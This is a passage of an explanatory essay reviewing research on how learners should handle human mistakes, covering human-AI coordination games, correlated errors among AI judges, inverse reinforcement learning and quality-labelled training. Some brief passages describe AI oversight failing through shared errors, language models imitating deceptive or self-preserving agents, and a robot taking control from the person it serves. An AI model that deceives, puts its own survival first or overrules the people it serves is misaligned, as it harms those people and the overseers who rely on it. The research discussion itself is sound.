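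The evidence on language is mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models fail on similar everyday reasoning questions, and that one small model often matched individual people about as well as people matched one another. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), the models' errors were spread across categories much as people's were, although order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models. But *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, found no reliable link between the items human graders find hard and those the models find hard. Schneier and Sanders's description seems too sweeping for current models, but it still fits some tasks.

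### Partners that expect human mistakes

Foreseeing a mistake matters most when two parties have to act together. An opponent's mistake in a competitive game can only help a player who planned for the opponent's best move, but a player who counts on a perfect partner in a cooperative game can end up with the worst result available. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it.

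One experiment used a cooperative cooking game. Behavioural cloning produced a model of human players from about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and an agent then trained by reinforcement learning to score as highly as possible alongside that model. Other agents trained only with AI partners. Sixty people each played five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about level with the best of them in two, and its overall advantage was statistically significant. The agents trained without human data had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one.

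Carroll and colleagues also tried the cloned human model as a partner, though only in simulation. It generally did better than the agents that had never seen human play but worse than the agent trained to work with it, so the model was more useful for training a partner than as the partner.

They thought it unlikely that just any erratic training partner would have worked as well as a human-like one. Later work suggests that variety helps. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on a wide range of conventions played with 25 people in one of the same kitchens, and the teams scored higher than people did with an expert human partner. But the variety has to include what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that ignored its partner's preference for tomatoes and spoiled the tomato soup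 by adding onions.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, took on a much harder game. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and move simultaneously. They can't talk, but they need one another's support to win. The agent, Diplodocus, models each player as maximising

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

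where $u$ is the expected score, $\tau$ is a policy cloned from human games, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from it. A player with a high $\lambda$ plays like a person, mistakes included, and one with a low $\lambda$ plays to win. Diplodocus assumes that the others' values range up to 0.1, but after the first turn it uses 0.0001 for itself.

In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one agent and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the available score, when an equal share would be 14%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA, an agent trained without human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd, although it had been superhuman at a two-player version of the game. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, but its lead over DORA is clear.

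Chess provides the most detailed evidence, though from engines rather than people. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired strong engines with weak partners. The weak partner was usually a version of Maia, an engine trained to imitate human players, that played at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In one format, a coin flip before each move decided which teammate made it. The best agent simulated the next two moves, allowing for Maia's likely mistakes. Paired with Maia, it took 66.5% of the points against a team of Maia and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Without partners, it scored 14% against Leela.

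The agent's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's. Each reduced the probability of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the agent's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia partner lost 4.21. Part of this difference came from the agent inducing mistakes by the opposing Maia, so a predictable mistake is also easier for an opponent to exploit.

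Agents trained to play with Maia lost when Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened conventional engine of about the same strength that made different kinds of mistakes. This supports Schneier and Sanders's claim that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In another format, the stronger partner chose which type of piece to move and Maia chose the move. Another of the new agents won 60% of the points in this format, whereas Maia playing alone scored 40%, so matching the weaker partner completely was worse than correcting it.

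In all three games the machine foresees human mistakes, while Schneier and Sanders want people to foresee the machine's. The experiments make it plausible that foreseeing a machine's mistakes would help people too. But they give little reason to build human mistakes into the machine, since the best agents in all three games allowed for such mistakes without being designed to copy them.

### Mistakes that the overseer shares

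Catching a mistake is different from expecting one, because an overseer who would make the same mistake is unlikely to notice it. The clearest evidence comes from AI models that check other AI models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models grade other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. They measured similarity between models with a refinement of error consistency that counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' probabilities.

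Language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since better models also resemble good judges more closely. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked a much smaller Qwen2.5 model as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, even though Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

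Goel and colleagues also studied training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The strong model gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The researchers caution that both findings are correlations, because nobody has a good way to change which mistakes a model makes without also changing how capable it is.

More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this across 130 models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in other data. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Taking a vote doesn't solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At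 least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Schneier and Sanders think having a model check its own work can help to some extent, but this approach has the same difficulty. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how models apply a concept when they write answers and when they evaluate them. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed.

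There is less evidence about human overseers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how people tolerate a model's errors when the answer sounds plausible and checking it takes effort, which suggests that natural-looking mistakes are harder to catch. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the Dutch word puzzles that people found easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. A model that failed wherever people fail could not have helped with those puzzles.

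None of these studies tested Schneier and Sanders's proposal directly. A direct test would vary how human-like a model's mistakes are, keep its accuracy fixed, and count how many of the mistakes a human reviewer catches.

### When likeness helps and when it hurts

Whether human-like mistakes are easier to catch depends largely on how the check works. Counting surgical instruments reveals a missing clamp even if the person counting would have forgotten it too. In double-entry bookkeeping, the totals fail to match no matter who made the error. These checks only require someone to know in advance what kind of mistake to look for, so they work well for human-like mistakes. A second opinion may miss such mistakes, because the reviewer works through the same problem and may go wrong at the same point.

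Reviewers catch slips more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. Two people seldom drop the same carry in the same sum, so a reviewer will catch most slips of that kind, and knows what they look like. But a reviewer who also writes "seperate" won't correct it. A model with only human slips would be about as easy to review as a careful colleague, but a model that shared its reviewers' mistakes would fail where they most need help. An imitation learner picks up both kinds of error. Running it at a temperature near zero makes matters worse for the reviewer, because this removes the slips and keeps the mistakes that most people make.

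Predictability matters more when a person may have to take over in the middle of a task, because there is no time for a second opinion. Even then, the chess results suggest that a system can leave its partner in a manageable position without playing like the partner. An AI overseer has time to check answers, so it is usually better to choose a model whose mistakes differ from those of the system it checks, provided the model is accurate enough to be worth consulting.

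## The view that a learner should copy the aim and drop the mistakes

On the third view, a learner should treat demonstrations as evidence of what the demonstrators were trying to do, and then pursue that aim itself. Someone who forgets to carry a digit when adding two numbers was still trying to add them correctly, so the learner should give the correct sum. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a learner should in principle be able to outperform its demonstrators if it can work out what they intended.

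The view is most appealing where people fail at something they plainly care about. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A learner that copied this student exactly would learn to miss deadlines, but nobody who knew the student would think the student wanted to miss them.

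### Working backwards from choices to aims

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. In chess, the reward function "win the game" is shorter than a policy that lists the right move in every position, and it still applies in positions that nobody recorded.

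The method has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a set of reward functions that the demonstrator might have.
2. The designer assumes a model of how someone with a given reward function makes choices.
3. The learner calculates how probable the recorded actions would be under each reward function, and favours those that make the record likely.
4. The learner searches for behaviour that scores well on the inferred reward, whether or not any demonstrator behaved that way.

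Mistakes come in at the second step. The most common model there is noisy choice, also called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta V(s,a)}$$

Here $V(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, meaning the reward it brings now plus the reward the demonstrator can expect later. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks valuable actions. At $\beta = 0$ they choose actions at random, and as $\beta$ grows they get closer to always choosing the most valuable one.

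In this model, an action is a mistake whenever a more valuable one was available, and people make large mistakes less often than small ones. With $\beta = 1$, they take an action worth 1 less than the best about 37% as often as the best, and an action worth 5 less about 0.7% as often.

In the earlier example, 70% of people got a sum right and 30% dropped the carry. The model fits this if $\beta$ times the difference in value is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The learner concludes that people value the right answer more, and always gives it. For a single sum, this is no better than running a clone at a temperature near zero, because if most people got the sum wrong, the learner would conclude that they wanted the wrong answer.

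Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid demonstrators' mistakes when one reward function has to cover many situations. Suppose people answer ten sums that require carrying, and 90% of them are right on each of the first nine but only 40% on the last. The hypothesis that they want the correct total fits all ten sets of answers far better than the hypothesis that they want the total without the carry. A learner choosing between these two would get the last sum right, even though most people got it wrong.

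Misjudging $\beta$ is fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the error only rescales the inferred reward, with a loss that grows at most as the square of the mismatch. Assuming that mistakes are random is more dangerous. If a bias pulls most people the same way in every situation, the learner will take the bias for something they want.

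### Telling a preference from a bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Suppose a smoker lights up on nine days out of ten. With some made-up numbers, at least three accounts fit:

| Account | Value of smoking minus value of abstaining | How the person chooses | Days smoking |
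|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to smoke, chooses well | +2.2 | Noisy choice, $\beta = 1$ | 90% |
| Wants to quit, chooses badly | −1 | Noisy choice, $\beta = 1$, but craving adds 3.2 to the value of smoking at the moment of choice | 90% |
| Wants to quit, tends to do the opposite of what they want | −2.2 | $\beta = -1$ | 90% |

A helper would bring cigarettes if they believed the first account, but hide the cigarettes if they believed the second. The third account is absurd, but the record doesn't rule it out.

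Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and reward function fit the person if $p(R) = \pi$, the person's actual policy. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner fits. They prove it by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$.

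Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. We take buying nicotine patches as a sign that the smoker wants to quit, but the smoker might just enjoy buying patches. A learner that assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to an agent's model of the world, where the same ambiguity limits what we can predict about the agent's behaviour in new situations.

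### Why the simplest explanation may be useless

The usual advice is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour include some useless ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. One useless explanation is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do, and so never make a mistake. A third is that they hate everything they do and always choose the worst option.

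These explanations are short because a few extra lines can turn a program that reproduces the person's behaviour into any of them. This is true even if the best such program works by representing the person's real aims and biases. For example, adding "and whatever comes out is what the person wants" produces the second useless explanation. Reversing both the aims and the planner also adds little length and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether a person wants something or its opposite.

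Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a reasonable explanation is longer than the useless ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, and why, for example, an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

People still work out what others want every day, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these don't come from observation alone. A learner also needs a source for such assumptions beyond the behavior it observes.

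A learner might be able to tell a demonstrator's aim from its mistakes by looking inside the demonstrator. In one example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. Only one of Bob's 990 possible hands beats hers, so calling makes sense if she wants to win money. But she may instead want to flatter Bob by letting him win big, and have wrongly concluded from his confident play that he holds that one hand. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she calculated the odds from the cards or only from Bob's behaviour. Even then, we would have to trust that the labels in the program mean what they seem to mean.

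### Building in the biases, or learning them

Evans and colleagues added two well-known human failings, false belief and hyperbolic discounting, to the choice model. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, which strongly favors nearby rewards. Suppose $k = 1$ and someone values a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut shop at 6. If the café is five steps away and the shop three, the café is worth $10/6 \approx 1.7$ and the shop $6/4 = 1.5$, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the shop is worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, only $10/3 \approx 3.3$, so the person goes into the shop instead.

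In one test, a simulated agent ate at the donut shop on two trips and at the café on one. A model without this bias inferred that the agent preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café, because on the café trip it took a longer route to avoid the donut shop. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% also thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is only modest support because the people were almost evenly split. The match also shows only that the model's assumptions resemble people's, not that those assumptions are right.

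Recent papers address more kinds of failings. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers the effects of imperfect memory from a person's actions, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers demonstrators who are still learning, whereas earlier methods assumed that a demonstrator's policy stayed fixed.

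No designer can list every bias in advance, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planner from data with a neural network. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the designer knows the demonstrator's aims in some tasks, or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, moving around grids, and measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred aims.

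The learner averaged 67.0% when it assumed a perfect demonstrator and 79.7% when it assumed noisy choice. When it learned the planner instead, it averaged 89.5% if the designer supplied the aims for some tasks, and 86.4% if the network started out close to optimal. With neither kind of help it averaged 2.6%, roughly what we would expect from the impossibility result.

The learned planners were less precise than an exact planner. When the demonstrator was perfect, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results seem more favorable to learning than that conclusion suggests, because the exact planner scored only 8.7% with two of the noisy demonstrators and averaged 71.9% over all twelve.

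If the learner knows the demonstrator's bias, mistakes can even make the aim easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four sets of priorities. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the priorities, so the manoeuvre revealed only 0.004 of the 1.386 nats of information needed to identify them. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough and merged normally otherwise, which revealed 0.696 nats, about half of what the learner needed.

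The benefit depends on having the right model of the demonstrator. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as merely noisy, inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether. The learner often did much better if it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. All these demonstrators were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, nobody has access to real people's true reward functions to check the answer against.

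### Rankings, ratings and outcomes

Another way to supply the missing assumptions is to have someone say which demonstrations are better. Brown and colleagues did this with a method called T-REX. It trains a network to give each situation $s$ a reward $\hat r(s)$, so that better demonstrations earn higher totals. For two demonstrations $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, the probability that $\tau_j$ ranks higher is

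$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}}$$

This is the noisy-choice model again, but now the choice is between whole demonstrations. Most inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that makes the demonstrators seem nearly optimal, which limits the learner to their level of skill. T-REX infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, then trains an agent to maximise it. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) points out that strict rankings also rule out the explanation that the demonstrator wants nothing.

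Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from a partly trained program. It beat the best demonstration in seven of them; in Breakout, for example, it scored 221 against 32. It scored nothing in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q*bert, it scored 32,346 against 800 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge. No demonstration contained this trick, and the inferred reward tracked the real score poorly, so a learner can beat its demonstrators without recovering their aim.

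Trained on demonstrations by novice human players, T-REX beat the best human in three of five games. Brown and colleagues also had online workers rank the program's demonstrations. The workers ranked between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrations in five of eight games.

People who rank things have biases too, which matters for language models because developers commonly train them on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate $\beta$ for each choice instead of one for all of them. A second language model estimates how likely it is that a bias influenced each choice, and choices that were probably biased get a low $\beta$ and count for less.

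In one experiment, simulated people picked the biased answer three times out of four. With a fixed $\beta$, the model trained on their choices gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time. A model that simply imitated those choices would have been right about 25% of the time. The trained model did worse because maximising an inferred reward favours whatever the majority picks. With the varying $\beta$, the model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

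The gain depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. It was more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, and at most 1 point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%. The judge supplies the method's normative assumptions, so the method can't remove a shared mistake that the judge doesn't recognise.

If anyone can check a task's result, the designer can train the learner on that result instead of the demonstrations. An answer key marks a sum with a dropped carry as wrong, however many people make that mistake, and developers of driving systems can add reinforcement learning to a cloned policy to penalise crashes. But the result has to capture the aim. When it didn't for Carey's walking robot, the robot leaned forward until it fell over.

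### Modelling what is true instead of what people say

A learner can apply the same approach to statements by looking for the truth behind what people write. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a language model trained to imitate people is imitating agents with goals, some of whom deceive others or put their own survival first. A prompt can unintentionally lead the model to imitate such an agent. Telling the model to make only true statements does not guarantee that it will, because people given that instruction sometimes lie or make errors, and a good imitator would do the same.

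Bengio and colleagues also doubt that imitation keeps a system at human level, because the system learns from almost everyone's writing and can run as millions of copies that communicate with each other. Their view is much gloomier than Cohen and Hutter's argument, which was only about extinction, although Michael Cohen co-wrote both papers.

Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains what people say instead of imitating it, and that is meant to have no goals of its own. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. If someone has written that AI will never surpass humans, the system takes it as a fact that someone wrote this, and estimates separately whether the claim is true.

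Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design further. Most text enters the training data in the form "this person claimed X". The system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the claim. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter as plain facts. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Under these and other assumptions, they prove that

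$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any one level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small but doesn't measure them. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and nobody has yet specified an algorithm for labelling the data.

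The design also faces a version of the smoker problem. If almost everyone says X, X may be true and widely known, or it may be a common misconception. Bengio and colleagues expect the design to favor the truth because a single fact can explain what many separate sources say, but they present this as an assumption that needs testing. A popular myth can also explain what many sources say. Measurements and proofs can help settle questions in physics, but are less help with questions about what people want.

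### Actions with hidden reasons

A learner that removes mistakes may also remove actions that were right. In the earlier siren example, the learner can't hear why the driver sometimes brakes. The noisy-choice model treats the braking as a rare mistake, and a learner that then optimises the inferred reward will never brake, even when there is a siren. The clone would at least brake for a few sirens by chance.

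The same error can lead a machine to overrule the person it is meant to help. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in their method. They reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also cite evidence that people sometimes prefer a machine to follow the intention behind an instruction instead of its wording. This defence is reasonable for well-studied biases, but it doesn't cover a learner that treats every action it can't explain as a mistake.

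The agent had a good reason to take the longer route to the café, since the shortest one passes the donut shop. A learner given only the map and the destination would treat the detour as a mistake and recommend the shortest route.

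## The view that a learner should know the mistakes but not make them

Inferring people's aims is hard, as the smoker example shows, and the fourth view doesn't require it. The learner trains on everything the demonstrators did, good and bad, with labels for how good it was. When the learner acts on its own, its designer sets the label to "good".

### How a quality label works

Labelled training gives behavioural cloning one more input, the label $c$, and fits

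$$P(a \mid s, c)$$

Conditioning gives the learner an extra input that selects whose behaviour it produces, without changing the loss function. In some chess engines, this input is a player's rating.

In the earlier case, 600 people in a thousand drop the carry, so lowering a clone's temperature makes it drop the carry more often. If an answer key labels each answer "good" or "bad", a learner set to "good" always gives the right total, because every answer with that label was right. Set to "bad", it drops the carry, which would help a tutoring program anticipate a pupil's mistakes.

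Often nobody has labels for single actions, only a record of how each attempt turned out. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what a learner gains by imitating only the successful attempts. By Bayes' rule, its policy is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the demonstrators' policy, $Q(s,a)$ is their chance of success after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is their average chance of success in that situation. An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as common.

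Russo proves that this never lowers the success rate if the learner fits the formula exactly, but the improvement may be tiny. In one example, demonstrators choose equally often between two arms of a slot machine that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The learner's success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better arm.

### Tagging the text a language model learns from

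In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used labels in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In one test, an automatic classifier scored each sentence for toxicity (rude or threatening language), and a tag before the sentence marked it as good or bad. After training, they put a "good" tag in the prompt when generating text. Other tests used the same method for personal information and for Python code that broke a style guide.

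Tagging cut the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a passage is toxic. Since the same classifier also chose the tags, the result doesn't show how much of a difference people would have noticed.

The obvious alternative is to filter out bad examples before training. Korbak and colleagues dropped documents with low average scores and repeated the rest, so that the model trained on the same amount of text. Filtering ranked first or second at reducing unwanted output in every test, and it beat tagging on code style. But in the tests on personal information and code style, it reduced general ability more than any other method, as measured by how far the model's output diverged from a much larger model's. This loss is uncertain, because the filtered model was better than the tagged one at writing working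 code.

Tags worked best when the model saw them throughout training. The score for personal information was then 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when the model saw tags only in the second half. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) likewise found a benefit from starting safety training at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) makes a stronger case for keeping bad examples. The researchers mixed posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content, into clean web text. Adding more 4chan posts made the basic model more toxic but, up to a point, made it less toxic after the researchers had steered it away from such language.

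### Mistakes followed by corrections

A label can also come after the mistake. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on computer-generated school-level maths problems with step-by-step solutions. Before each step, with a fixed probability, they inserted the start of a wrong step that relied on a number not yet worked out. They followed it with a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step.

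Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so training data with more mistakes contained fewer problems. The table gives accuracy on problems with 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in training, in the version that puts the question first. The last column gives the average accuracy across all the tests, including easier ones.

| Chance of a mistake before each step | 23-operation problems | All tests |
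|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 81.7% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| 0.4 | 90.2% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 97.5% |

The models seldom copied the mistakes. With a mistake rate of 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. If two right steps and eight wrong ones are possible at some point and the mistake rate is 0.5, each right step has a probability of about 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so sampling at a low temperature picks a right one. This depends on the mistakes being random. If the training data had the same wrong step every time, that step would be the most likely choice, and the model would have to make the mistake before correcting it.

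Ye and colleagues also tried excluding the wrong steps from the loss, so that training never rewarded the model for predicting them, but this barely changed accuracy.

Detecting a wrong step was much easier than fixing it. After light extra training, a model trained only on error-free solutions could detect its own wrong steps with 99% accuracy. But having it retry after each detected error raised its score on the hardest problems only from 78% to 80%. Fine-tuning a small number of added parameters on mistakes and corrections didn't help much either. Retraining all the parameters did help, but took about as much compute as pretraining. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend including the corrections in pretraining.

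They suspected that ordinary text teaches little of this, because writers delete their mistakes. Yet *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some ability to recover from inserted errors in every model tested, including models not advertised as trained for it. Training on corrections doesn't always add to that ability. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a model fine-tuned on verified corrections got better at predicting them but not reliably better at recovering from errors. The study was a small pilot, and the model already answered 86–92% of the questions correctly.

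### What filtering throws away

Developers who train a model on worked answers usually keep only those that reach the right result. This discards any sound steps in the failed attempts, including places where the solver noticed an error and recovered.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained some models only on maths attempts with right answers and others only on attempts with wrong ones. Both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model, scored 53.5% on maths. On general reasoning, the version trained on wrong answers scored 66.2%, compared with 51.4% for the version trained on right answers. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the valid steps in failed attempts and to the greater variety of those attempts.

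I am cautious about the size of this effect. When an AI model sorted the 3,660 failed maths attempts by type of error, it put 2,599 under "evaluation system". If that means the answer checker was at fault, many of the "mistakes" may have been good reasoning. Only 2,024 of 8,697 failed attempts at MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell into that category. Training on those failed attempts gave an average lead of only about 2 points on maths, compared with 12 points on general reasoning in the first experiment.

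Some false starts also seem better left out. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that models generalised better after researchers removed the answers that branched most often into alternative approaches. The gain did not come from removing the longest answers.

### Robots that learn from good and bad attempts

Robots perform worse when they copy poor demonstrations. *AWLS* (2026) added noise to expert demonstrations until their success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 20%, then mixed them with clean ones. Every method did worse as the share of noisy demonstrations grew. Behavioural cloning produced both noisy and clean movements, while a method that gave more weight to better actions stayed closer to the clean ones.

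Filtering demonstrations often helps. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that when novices taught a robot to open a microwave, removing 40% of each person's demonstrations consistently improved the result. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) let the robot try the task, then trained a classifier to tell its successes from its failures. Using that classifier to filter the original demonstrations raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points.

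Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation*, compared filtering with labelling more directly. They trained a robot policy on human demonstrations, had it make 500 attempts at each simulated task, and used the results for further training. On a task that involved fitting a square nut over a peg, the success rates were:

| Further training | Success rate |
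|---|---|
| None | 78.8% |
| All attempts, without labels | 80.8% |
| Successful attempts only | 86.8% |
| Successful attempts and good parts of failed ones | 88.4% |
| All attempts, with quality labels | 91.2% |
| The same, choosing the best of 12 proposed actions | 93.2% |

The labels came from a critic, a second network that estimates how likely a short run of actions is to lead to success. With 250 trials per method, the gap between 88.4% and 91.2% could be due to chance. The case for training the critic on failures is stronger. Ren and colleagues' full system scored 77.6% when trained on human demonstrations and 100 successful attempts, and adding 50 failures raised this to 88.0%.

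Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses labels on a larger scale. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) put the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before each recorded action, depending on how much the action improved the robot's prospects. Practice on the robot, together with human corrections, roughly halved failures at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and more than doubled successes per hour. On a simpler laundry task, a method that gave poor actions less weight produced a much slower robot from the same data. In another test, the labelled system learned to stop folding shirts with the collar facing down, and succeeded 97% of the time.

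Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) use more detailed labels in the company's next model, *π0.7*. They record the speed of each attempt, score its quality from 1 to 5, and mark the segments that contain mistakes. At run time they ask the model for high speed, high quality and no mistakes. They report that these labels let them add poor demonstrations and failures to the training data without hurting performance, and that a model without the labels would average different ways of doing the task.

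### Labels that miss the mistake

These methods are better at removing a robot's own mistakes than those of its teachers. Ren and colleagues labelled every human demonstration good, and Amin and colleagues did the same with human corrections, a choice they call reasonable if experts always give good corrections. Any mistake the teachers shared was therefore labelled good too.

Judging attempts by their outcome may not solve this. Suppose 99% of demonstrators make a mistake but still succeed half the time, while the other 1% avoid it and always succeed. By Russo's formula, the share of successful attempts that avoid the mistake is $0.01/0.505$, or about 2%, so a learner that imitates successful attempts would still make the mistake about 98% of the time. If all the demonstrators made it, the learner would always make it too. Most speeding drivers, for example, arrive safely, so imitating trips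 labeled as crash-free would hardly reduce speeding, while imitating trips labeled as within the speed limit would remove it.

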